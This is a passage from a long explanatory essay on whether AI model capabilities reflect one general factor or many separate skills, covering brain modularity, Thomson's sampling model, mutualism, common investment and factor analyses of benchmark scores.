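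The fourth network is also evidence for the other side. It is named for its response to many kinds of demanding tasks, and neuroscientists describe it as domain-general. John Duncan, who named it, has long linked it to Spearman's general factor. So the human brain seems to combine several specialized networks with at least one general network, and technical competence depends in large part on the general one. Cosmides and colleagues could accept this, since they also allow for some general-purpose mechanisms.

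The case is weaker for social reasoning than for language. Brain scans show which regions become more active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Autistic people who have trouble inferring what others think often also have differences in sensory processing and planning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence from impaired patients for modules in higher thought.

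### Many tools or one insight

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long debate about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours. Hanson thought it very unlikely, largely because he had a different view of what intelligence is.

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average. He argues that brains achieve this with many well-honed modules and a lot of accumulated content, so an inventor could not improve all of it by changing one part. Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who heard it was coming might have imagined one blacksmith creating it and then ruling the town. Hanson attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture,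 and thinks human modules differ only modestly from those of other primates.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, and progress since then makes that estimate look far too long. The poor forecast counts against the idea that people must build each tool separately, but not against the idea that a capable mind contains many tools.

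The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a related view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together, the services could be fully general, partly because some would develop new ones, without any single system having broad abilities and long-range goals of its own. This is a good description of how engineers could organise AI, but it explains little about what happens inside a model. One network can now translate the document and help design the circuit, so a company can sell two services that run on the same network.

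### One learning rule, many skills

Language models weaken part of this case. Before training, a model contains no arithmetic, grammar or knowledge of cheats. A single rule for adjusting connections then produces skill in all three. If one rule can do that, evolution did not need to supply a separate program for each skill, and Hanson's builders did not need to make the tools one by one.

Even the card task has a partial counterpart in language models. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), every model tested did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though nothing in the models' design favoured any subject. The match is partial because the comparison was between realistic and arbitrary rules, not between cheating and innocent mistakes, and because the models had learned from text by people who show the same effect. Still, the result makes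 it hard to argue that sensitivity to content requires an innate module.

Defenders of the separate-capabilities view can best respond by dropping the claim that modules are innate while maintaining that they exist. Carruthers, for example, does not require modules to be innate. A general learning rule can produce specialised parts. Han and colleagues cite an image-recognition network that was trained on both faces and objects and split into two sub-networks, one for each.

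Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes such divisions. Suppose a network has to represent a suspect's speed and a partner's anger at the same time, and one neuron carries their sum. A reading of 5 could mean 2 and 3 or 4 and 1, so later layers can't recover the two values. To combine physics with motive, Fodor's detective first had to keep them separate.

The second kind of interference happens during learning. Let L_A and L_B be the model's errors on two tasks. Training on task A changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces L_A. For a small step of size η, the resulting change in the error on task B is approximately

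ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

Each ∇ is a list of how fast that error rises as each connection gets stronger, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. If no connection matters to both tasks, every product is zero and training on A doesn't change the error on B. If the tasks need the same connections to move in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the error on B goes up. Putting the two skills on separate connections prevents this increase.

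Language models can develop specialised neurons without any pressure to save energy. Biologists have long suspected that brains specialise partly for that reason, since activity in a few neurons uses less energy than activity in many. Standard training does not penalise a language model for activating more neurons, yet Han and colleagues found that different domains used largely different neurons.

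The same formula shows that if two tasks need the same connections to move in the same direction, training on one improves the other. Interference is therefore a reason to separate skills only when they conflict, and skills that people classify separately may not. Mathematics and negotiation, for example, may conflict, or they may both benefit from a better way of keeping track of several possibilities.

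Experiments with smaller networks suggest that they do tend to separate their functions, but that this tendency does not reliably produce distinct modules. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two sub-networks that had to cooperate on a task. The sub-networks specialised only when very few connections ran between them, and even a moderate number of connections mixed their functions. A transformer's components are far less isolated than those sub-networks were. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network into clusters lowered its accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

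*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) found that networks share connections mainly between tasks with the same inputs and outputs, not between tasks that need the same calculation. A network may therefore learn addition twice if the numbers arrive through different inputs. This counts against the expectation that training discovers one reusable procedure, but it also complicates the case for separate capabilities. A language model receives all its text tasks and gives all its answers through the same channel, so those tasks may share connections.

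### What separate machinery would look like

If capabilities are separate, correlations between models' scores in distant domains should shrink towards zero once researchers correct for release date, model size and training data, but correlations within a domain should remain. Developers who concentrate on different skills should also produce models with different strengths, such as one that is strong in mathematics but average at persuasion, or the reverse.

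Human test scores are a problem for the modular view because they correlate positively even across very different mental tests. Carruthers can reply that modules may share parts. Hanson can reply that most tasks use many modules, so a general factor would appear even if each module varied independently. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the modular view harder to refute with test scores alone.

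Transfer between skills gives a sharper test of whether capabilities are separate. If they are, further training in mathematics should help with neighbouring skills such as physics problems but do little for negotiation, and it may harm skills that compete for the same connections. Broad gains from narrow training would be evidence against this view, though not decisive, because specialised parts of a network can apparently help each other. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that training that brought gains across tasks was associated with more specialisation than training that improved one task at the expense of others.

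Ablation should produce double dissociations, but researchers may have to ablate combinations of neurons to find them. Suppose one neuron's activation is a + b and another's is a − b, where a is used for one task and b for another. Disabling either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is a, so removing that combination damages only the first task.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied a network trained on 11 small tasks. They compared a task that required responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that required judging which of two stimuli was stronger. The double dissociation score was 0.00 when they ablated individual neurons and 0.47 when they ablated combinations of neurons. Failing to find specialised neurons is therefore weak evidence that tasks share machinery. However,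 a researcher who can choose among all possible combinations is much more likely to find a dissociation, and these two tasks had little in common.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent score on an IQ test does not justify assumptions about other kinds of ability. If capabilities are separate, a similar caution applies to safety tests. Developers also could not assume that a model lacks a skill just because nobody set out to train it. Web text includes sales manuals, sermons and hacking forums as well as algebra, and a model could acquire a separate skill from each.

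If language models resemble the human brain, only some of their capabilities would be separate, contrary to a strict version of this view. Mathematics, logic and programming would improve or decline together, because they would share something like the brain's multiple-demand network, while social skills would need their own training and tests.

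## The case for growth together without shared parts

A positive manifold can arise without a single ability behind all the tests. The tests may overlap with one another without all sharing any one ingredient. Separate skills may help each other grow. The companies that build language models may also pay to improve every skill at once.

### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, made the first of these points with dice. Each die stands for some small ingredient of a mind. A pupil's score on a test is the total shown by the dice that count towards it, and throwing all the dice again gives the next pupil. If one test uses 20 dice, another uses 21, and five dice count in both, the scores correlate at

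5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

Thomson built ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted in only one test, and no die counted in more than five. He threw all the dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and applied Spearman's criterion, on which a value of 1 indicates a general factor. The average was 1.04, which indicated a general factor even though the dice contained none.

Thomson had arranged those overlaps by hand, but in later versions of the model chance decides them. Suppose a mind has N small elements, all independent and equally important. One test uses each element with probability p₁, and a second test uses each with probability p₂. The tests then use about p₁N and p₂N elements, and they share about p₁p₂N. Putting these numbers into the rule for dice gives the expected correlation:

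r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

A test that uses 64% of the elements and one that uses 36% should correlate at about 0.48. This equals 0.8 × 0.6, the product of the square roots of the two shares, so each test behaves as if its weight on a general factor were the square root of its share. Any four such tests would pass the check that Spearman's four school subjects passed.

The essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes a computer simulation of the same idea. Eleven tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which went into every test. In one run with 1,000 simulated people, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in scores. The average over a thousand repetitions with new overlaps between the tests was 29%. A standard statistical check on the first run showed no need for a second factor. Real intelligence tests fail that check, so if anything the simulated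 scores fit a single factor too well.

Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed what he set out to avoid. Tredoux argues that an element that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so the model only replaces one g with "a gaggle of little gs". Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to coordinate the elements.

The formula suggests another limit, because small random overlaps can explain only weak correlations. Two tests that each use 80% of the elements correlate at 0.8, but each test also shares 80% of its elements with the other. If a model's mathematics and persuasion scores correlated strongly for the reason Thomson gave, training or damage that affected one ability would also affect much of the other. A safety tester would see little difference between this and a single general ability.

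### Shared bottlenecks

Process overlap theory, proposed by the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, does not assume a random draw. As Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a test question may use both processes specific to one domain, such as spatial ones, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing one's first answer. Many tests use executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every question.

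The chance of solving a question is a product, with one S-shaped curve for each domain l that the question involves:

P = ∏ₗ σ(Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)).

Here θₗₘ is the person's level on process m in domain l, with executive processes counted as their own domain. As in the standard examination model, b is difficulty and a is how sharply success depends on ability. Levels add up within a domain, so one strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but the curves multiply across domains, so strength in one domain can't make up for failure in another. Someone with a 90% chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance of managing the executive part will solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%.

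Weak executive processes therefore lower verbal, spatial and numerical scores alike, so the scores correlate. The theory also explains why verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with spatial ones, which Thomson's random draw does not explain.

A language model might have bottlenecks too. A model that loses track of its goal after twenty pages will fail at long proofs and long negotiations. Fixing that fault would raise its scores on both, even if its knowledge of algebra and of people had nothing in common.

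Conway and Kovacs's theory does not specify which executive processes exist or how they are related. Conway and colleagues left this open on purpose, because research on attention supports no single account. But if the executive processes turn out to correlate with one another, the theory will be hard to distinguish from the claim that executive attention is the general ability.

### Skills that help each other grow

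Suppose a survey of lakes finds that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plant. Ecologists would not have to conclude that lakes differ in some single underlying quality, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), applied the same reasoning to mental skills and called it mutualism. The level xᵢ of each skill grows at the rate

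dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other skills. The first term is growth that the skill would manage alone: fast at first, then levelling off at a limit Kᵢ, with aᵢ setting the speed. The second term is help from the other skills, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps skill i. Better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory.

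Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

If two skills help each other with a strength of 0.5, a person whose limits are both 3 ends up with a level of 6 in each. If the first limit is 4 instead, the final levels are about 7.3 and 6.7, so raising only the first limit also raises the second skill. If the two limits vary independently and with equal variance across people, the final levels correlate at 0.8.

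With more skills, much weaker help between them is enough to make scores correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills and independent limits. Without any help between skills, the correlations were close to zero. With weak help between all skills (every M set to 0.05), they were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The pattern held when about a fifth of the interactions were harmful. Another simulation had no help between skills but gave the limits a common cause, as Spearman might have done, and the scores looked almost the same.

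In this model, two people can have the same overall score for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language. Two AI models with the same average score could also differ in this way.

In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out that weak interactions fit the evidence on children, whose transfer between skills is often slight and limited to related abilities. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that mutualism should make correlations strengthen through childhood, whereas the general factor seems stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute that premise.

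In a language model, mutualism would operate during training. A network that has become better at following arguments can learn more from a physics textbook, and learning physics may in turn make it better at following arguments. The two skills could still end up in different parts of the network.

### Paying for everything at once

Epoch AI describes a "contingent" world in which developers work on each ability separately. Scores can still rise together, even if the abilities share no parts and don't improve one another, because customers want models that can do everything and developers work to meet that demand. But "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so broad progress continues only while developers keep funding it.

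Developers' spending fits this view. They have invested heavily in specialised material for reinforcement learning, including environments for particular industries. Such an environment might be an imitation accounting system in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. If practice in one environment improved every capability, it would seem odd to build another for each industry.

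Epoch AI treats this spending as only suggestive evidence about how far training transfers, since developers might buy specialised environments even if the training transfers very well. Similarly, an airline trains experienced pilots on its own aircraft even though they learned from their earlier flying. A few extra points of performance in a profitable industry may justify the cost, and training on a wide variety of environments may be the best way to build a general ability.

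A simple calculation shows how strong a general factor common investment can produce. Suppose two skills share no parts, and a model's score on each is its developer's overall investment plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If investment has variance V across the models, the two scores have covariance V and each has variance V + 1, so

r = V / (V + 1).

Investment differs greatly across several generations of models, and with V = 4 the skills correlate at 0.8. It differs much less among models of a single generation, and with V = 0.25 the correlation is only 0.2.

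For five such tests, the first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, it captures (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation. That share is 84% across generations and 36% within one, compared with 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. The difference comes only from which models are compared, because the machinery inside them is the same in both cases.

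Correlations of this kind could still be useful to a safety tester. If the same budget funds training in both mathematics and hacking, a jump in a new model's mathematics score is a reason to expect better hacking. But this inference depends on the developer's priorities. A company that spent its whole budget on hacking could produce a dangerous model with an ordinary mathematics score.

Release dates allow a rough check on real models. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) removed the effect of release date from the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so timing explains part of the general factor, but a large general factor remains. Common investment could explain some of what remains, because two companies that release models in the same month may have spent very different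 amounts. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping web text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Either could raise scores together without a shared mechanism.

### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations alone will not settle whether one general factor or many separate abilities produce test scores. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds the two statistically indistinguishable, though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. The notebook *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests checking the geometry of the scores instead. If one factor drives five tests, the expected scores of all AI models lie along a straight line in five-dimensional space, whereas thousands of separate abilities impose no such limit. Testers could average out noise by running each AI model many times,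 but skills specific to one test would still push scores off the line, and Spearman's theory allows for such skills.

Experiments on the models themselves are more promising. The explanations make different predictions about, say, mathematics and negotiation:

| Why the scores correlate | Effect on negotiation of more training in mathematics | Effect on negotiation of disabling the parts used for mathematics |
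|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Clear improvement | Clear damage |
| Many small shared elements | Improvement in proportion to the overlap | Damage in proportion to the overlap |
| Shared executive processes | Improvement if the training strengthens those processes | Damage if the disabled parts include those processes |
| Skills that help each other grow | Faster progress in later training on negotiation | None, because the help came during training |
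| Common investment | None | None |

Common investment makes the same predictions as the separate-capabilities view, because it is in effect that view plus an explanation of why the scores correlate. It also predicts that the correlations will weaken when developers' priorities diverge. If a developer stopped funding negotiation but kept increasing its spending on everything else, negotiation scores should stall, whereas they should keep rising if there were one general ability.

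Common investment has the most trouble explaining skills that nobody invested in. Tredoux gives the example of algebraic topology, an abstract branch of mathematics that people can do although evolution did not select for it. Similarly, if a model is good at something its developers never worked on, investment in that skill cannot be the reason. Thomson's model and process overlap theory explain such skills more easily, because a new task can draw on elements or processes that already exist.

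A defender of common investment can answer that developers also invest in skills they didn't aim for, because training on web text improves those too. A convincing counterexample would have to be a skill that the developer didn't plan for and that is missing from the training data.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models have not already seen its contents, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Developers could run this test more easily because they have their own training records. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known ones a biased sample.

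## What correlations between benchmarks show

To look for a general factor in AI models, a researcher starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark varies by the same amount, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and extracts the principal components. The first component captures as much of the variation as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

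The formula for five equally correlated tests extends to any number k. The first component's share of the total variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

When the correlations differ, putting their average into this formula gives the first component's minimum share. The share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every correlation is 0.5, the first component's share is 63% with four benchmarks but only 51% with forty. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, it is still 25%.

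The percentage also depends on the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that principal component analysis treats all the variation in scores as shared. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, which can absorb quirks such as an instruction that confuses some models. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, a general factor explains a share r of the variance. With four benchmarks that correlate at 0.5, the first principal component explains 63% of the variance, while the general factor explains 50%.

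Chance alone can produce a large first component, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis measures how large by shuffling each benchmark's scores across the models, which leaves only accidental correlations, and extracting the components again. Krakauer did this 10,000 times for each set of scores. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the largest component explained more than 45% of the variation in one in twenty shuffles. With seven models, that threshold was 64%. A component in the real scores must exceed the relevant threshold to count as more than noise.

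### One factor or eight

The cognitive scientist Ryan Burnell and colleagues carried out the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, using 29 models and 34 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. As Kearns recounts, the factors were far from independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The three factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

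In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who criticised mutualism, analysed a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and used 12 tests. The results fitted a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The researchers had hoped to group the tests into categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted.

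Later studies seem to disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation and had a weight above 0.76 on every benchmark. But *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. The factors include long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, graduate-level reasoning, and social and ethical judgement.

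Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor that accounted for more variation than a single average task, and aimed to cover 85% of the total variation. This rule tends to keep too many factors. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks and nine models, a second component easily met the rule but was no larger than those that shuffled scores often produce. The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are stable, however. When they left out a random 30% of the models, the factors turned by less than 14 degrees, which is close agreement by the usual standard.

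The same scores can also be described either by one general factor or by several separate skills. Suppose two mathematics tests and two reading tests each have a weight of 0.7 on a general factor. A second factor contrasts the two subjects, with weights of 0.5 for mathematics and −0.5 for reading. The correlation between two tests is the product of their weights on the general factor plus the product of their weights on the second factor. Tests of the same subject therefore have a correlation of 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and tests of different subjects have a correlation of 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24.

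Replacing those factors with a "mathematics skill" and a "reading skill" gives the same correlations, 0.74 and 0.24, if each subject's tests have a weight of 0.85 on their own skill and 0.14 on the other. Statisticians call this change a rotation, and we cannot tell from the scores which version is right, however many scores we have. The eight skills are therefore weak evidence against a general ability, just as a large first component is weak evidence for one.

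Scores can at least show how much more closely tests agree when they cover the same subject. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so sharing a subject made surprisingly little difference. (Epoch AI's account gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It also swaps the two medians once, but it describes agreement between categories as "nearly as high", which confirms that 0.68 is the figure between categories.)

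The 0.68 figure nevertheless overstates the evidence for the general-ability view, because Epoch AI did not correct it for release date or computing power. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would score the newer of those two higher. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

### Claudiness

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's benchmark results into one number. When Epoch AI built it from 39 benchmarks, that number predicted most of the benchmark scores well. In a separate principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explained about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with the twelve largest ranging from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

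The second component was only about as large as random data might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work over many steps, and negative for understanding video and the hardest mathematics. One researcher at Epoch AI described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and a colleague recognised this as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

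Chance alone would be unlikely to sort the models by company this neatly, so Claudiness is probably real, though small. It fits the idea that developers invest in skills one at a time, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the pattern doesn't show that the skills are separate inside the models. A company that invested more in one subject could produce the same profile even if its models used much of the same machinery for different subjects.

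Filling in missing scores makes the first component look stronger than it should. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five models whose other scores were most similar. If a model is excellent at everything except reading maps but hasn't taken the map test, this method gives it the map score of other excellent models, and the data won't show its weakness.

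The difference between companies persists in newer models, though the leaders have moved closer together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On single-domain versions of the index, Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering despite its higher overall score.

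### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers are starting to specialise, correlations between benchmark scores should fall over time. Krakauer looked for this decline in four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
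| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then emerged, separating models that search deeply from models that recall widely.

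But the last period has only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Even with seven models, the first component of shuffled scores reaches 64% of the variation in one case out of twenty. The final row of the table therefore can't show that the general factor fell to 64%, or even that there still was one. Krakauer calls the second dimension suggestive and says it needs more data.

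A comparison of the two middle periods is sounder, though it covers only seven models in each. When Krakauer included GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the earlier period and 77% in the later one. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies adopting different designs and training methods.

Two simpler explanations are also possible. The first is that the earlier period includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-benchmark set, and a wide range of overall strength pushes correlations up. If the later models were closer in strength, the correlations would fall even without specialisation. The second is that scores on the older benchmarks were approaching their ceiling. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%, and once most models score near the top of a test, the differences between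 them are largely noise.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the general factor and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and Krakauer infers that skills trade off against each other. Most of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. Subtracting a factor that weights the benchmarks evenly leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If k remainders have equal variance and add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

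Only departures from that average are informative about the models, and some are large. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic correlates with short programs at 0.53, but school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlate at −0.80. The two mathematics tests therefore fall into different groups, each with a similarly hard test from another subject. Apart from the general factor, difficulty seems to divide these benchmarks better than subject does.

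### Release date, size and family

Across all of Krakauer's models, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation on the five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40–60% on human intelligence tests. Release date inflates this figure, since it alone accounts for 47–72% of the variation on each benchmark. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component fell to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still supported one component. Zhu's analysis of twelve benchmarks found a smaller general factor that also clearly survived the correction.

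Model size is the other obvious common cause. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models, from under 1 billion connections to about 140 billion, on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. Two sets that both involve remembering the attributes of listed objects were among the most closely correlated (0.93), while a set about sports and a set of logic puzzles about liars were barely correlated (0.11). After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

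Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model" to separate size from ability. In ordinary factor analysis, scores depend on abilities and abilities depend on nothing. Kearns adds a second step:

ability = w · log(size) + remainder,
score = weight · ability + error.

Before fitting, Kearns also transforms the scores to straighten the S-shaped curve they follow as ability rises. The transformation also allows for guessing, since a model that guesses gets about half of all two-option questions right.

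Kearns's results do not rule out a general factor. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tests shared, whereas the structured model gave three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for the AI models' size. But when Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation had broken up the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference. Kearns's model also lets the factors correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

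Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that two models of the same size can differ in ways that show up across many kinds of puzzle. Kearns hid one set of puzzles at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56. Predictions from abilities estimated on the other 18 sets had an average error of 1.16 with the structured model and 1.47 with principal components. The difference between these two methods could easily be luck, but both predicted scores far better than size did.

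It isn't clear that the correlations should be corrected for size. If larger models do better because they have more general ability, the correction also removes some of the effect of that ability. The corrected figure of 0.48 is useful for the narrower question of whether some models do better across benchmarks than others of the same size. They do, but possibly because they had better training data or bigger budgets, as the common-investment explanation predicts.

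Many openly available models are also adapted from the same base model. If a base model is unusually good at both mathematics and prose, the models adapted from it are too, and a hundred of them then look like a hundred independent pieces of evidence that the two abilities are linked. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* corrects for this in more than 1,500 models with scores on six benchmarks. It finds three linked abilities, with general problem-solving contributing to instruction following, which in turn contributes to mathematical reasoning.

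In that chain, better problem-solving would improve a model's mathematics, but practice in mathematics alone would not improve its problem-solving. The direction of causation is inferred from already trained models and depends on statistical assumptions, but a training experiment could test it directly. Shared training text is harder to control for because developers seldom publish their training data.

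### Social and strategic skill

These analyses provide much less evidence about social and strategic competence than about technical competence. Krakauer's core benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Kearns's puzzles include one set on detecting sarcasm, but most of the rest concern logic, language or keeping track of objects. Epoch AI's data include a collection of video games, which has one of the larger weights on the first component (0.27), but the games have no opponents who negotiate or bluff.

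Maimon and colleagues report a factor for social and ethical judgement, but it is weak. The test with the highest weight, which asks whether online comments are toxic, has a weight of only 0.38, so the factor accounts for 14% of the variation on that test. The second-highest is MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Language models named the factors after reading summaries of the leading tasks, and the weights don't fully justify the name of this one.

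The same numbers are also weak evidence for shared ability. The eight factors together account for at least 62% of the variation on every task. On the toxicity test, the seven factors with no social label therefore account for at least 48%, more than three times as much as the social factor. So recognising toxic comments seems to improve largely along with other language skills. The same may not be true of persuading someone or noticing that a negotiating partner is bluffing, because a model can label insults well without being able to influence anybody.

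A strong general factor does not guarantee that tests agree, even when the tests are more abstract. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. The average score on the three correlated at 0.86 with a set of ordinary benchmarks, but one of the tests, a visual pattern-completion puzzle, correlated at only 0.09. They tested only ten models, so a true correlation as high as 0.6 could have produced the 0.09 by chance.

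### Real work

Another limitation is that most of the benchmarks have answers that are easy to grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so benchmark scores may rise together partly because developers can train for all of them in the same way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models for the tests themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye instead gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning a research project, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues' work. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

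A model can rank high on the Epoch Capabilities Index and still not work to the standard expected of an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met that standard. One likely reason, they note, is that benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI rather than performance against people.

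Even if the general factor were very strong, two models with the same index score could differ in the quality of their real work. Suppose the index correlated at 0.9 with the quality of real work, across models whose work scores had a standard deviation of 25 points (both figures are invented). The index would then account for 81% of the variation in work scores. The remaining variation would have a standard deviation of 25 × √0.19, or about 11 points. For two models with the same index score, the difference between their work scores would have a standard deviation of 11 × √2, or about 15 points, so gaps of 10 or 20 points would be common.

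## Whether training in one domain improves another

Benchmark correlations come from models that also differ in age, size and training text. A training experiment removes most of these differences. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then give the original and the copy the same programming test. The two were identical before the training, so if the copy does clearly better, the mathematics training must have helped.

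The training may have helped without teaching the model anything about programming. A base model, which has had only pre-training, mostly just continues text. It may solve a problem and then keep writing, or put its answer where the grading program can't find it. Training on any task with checkable answers tends to fix these faults, which raises scores in other domains too. This is called elicitation, which means bringing out a capability the model already had.

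In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 36.4 to 60.6. That gain of 24.2 points was almost as large as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics itself. But in *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the model before any of this training, using different settings, and it scored 73.4 on the same benchmark, so the puzzles may not have taught it any mathematics.

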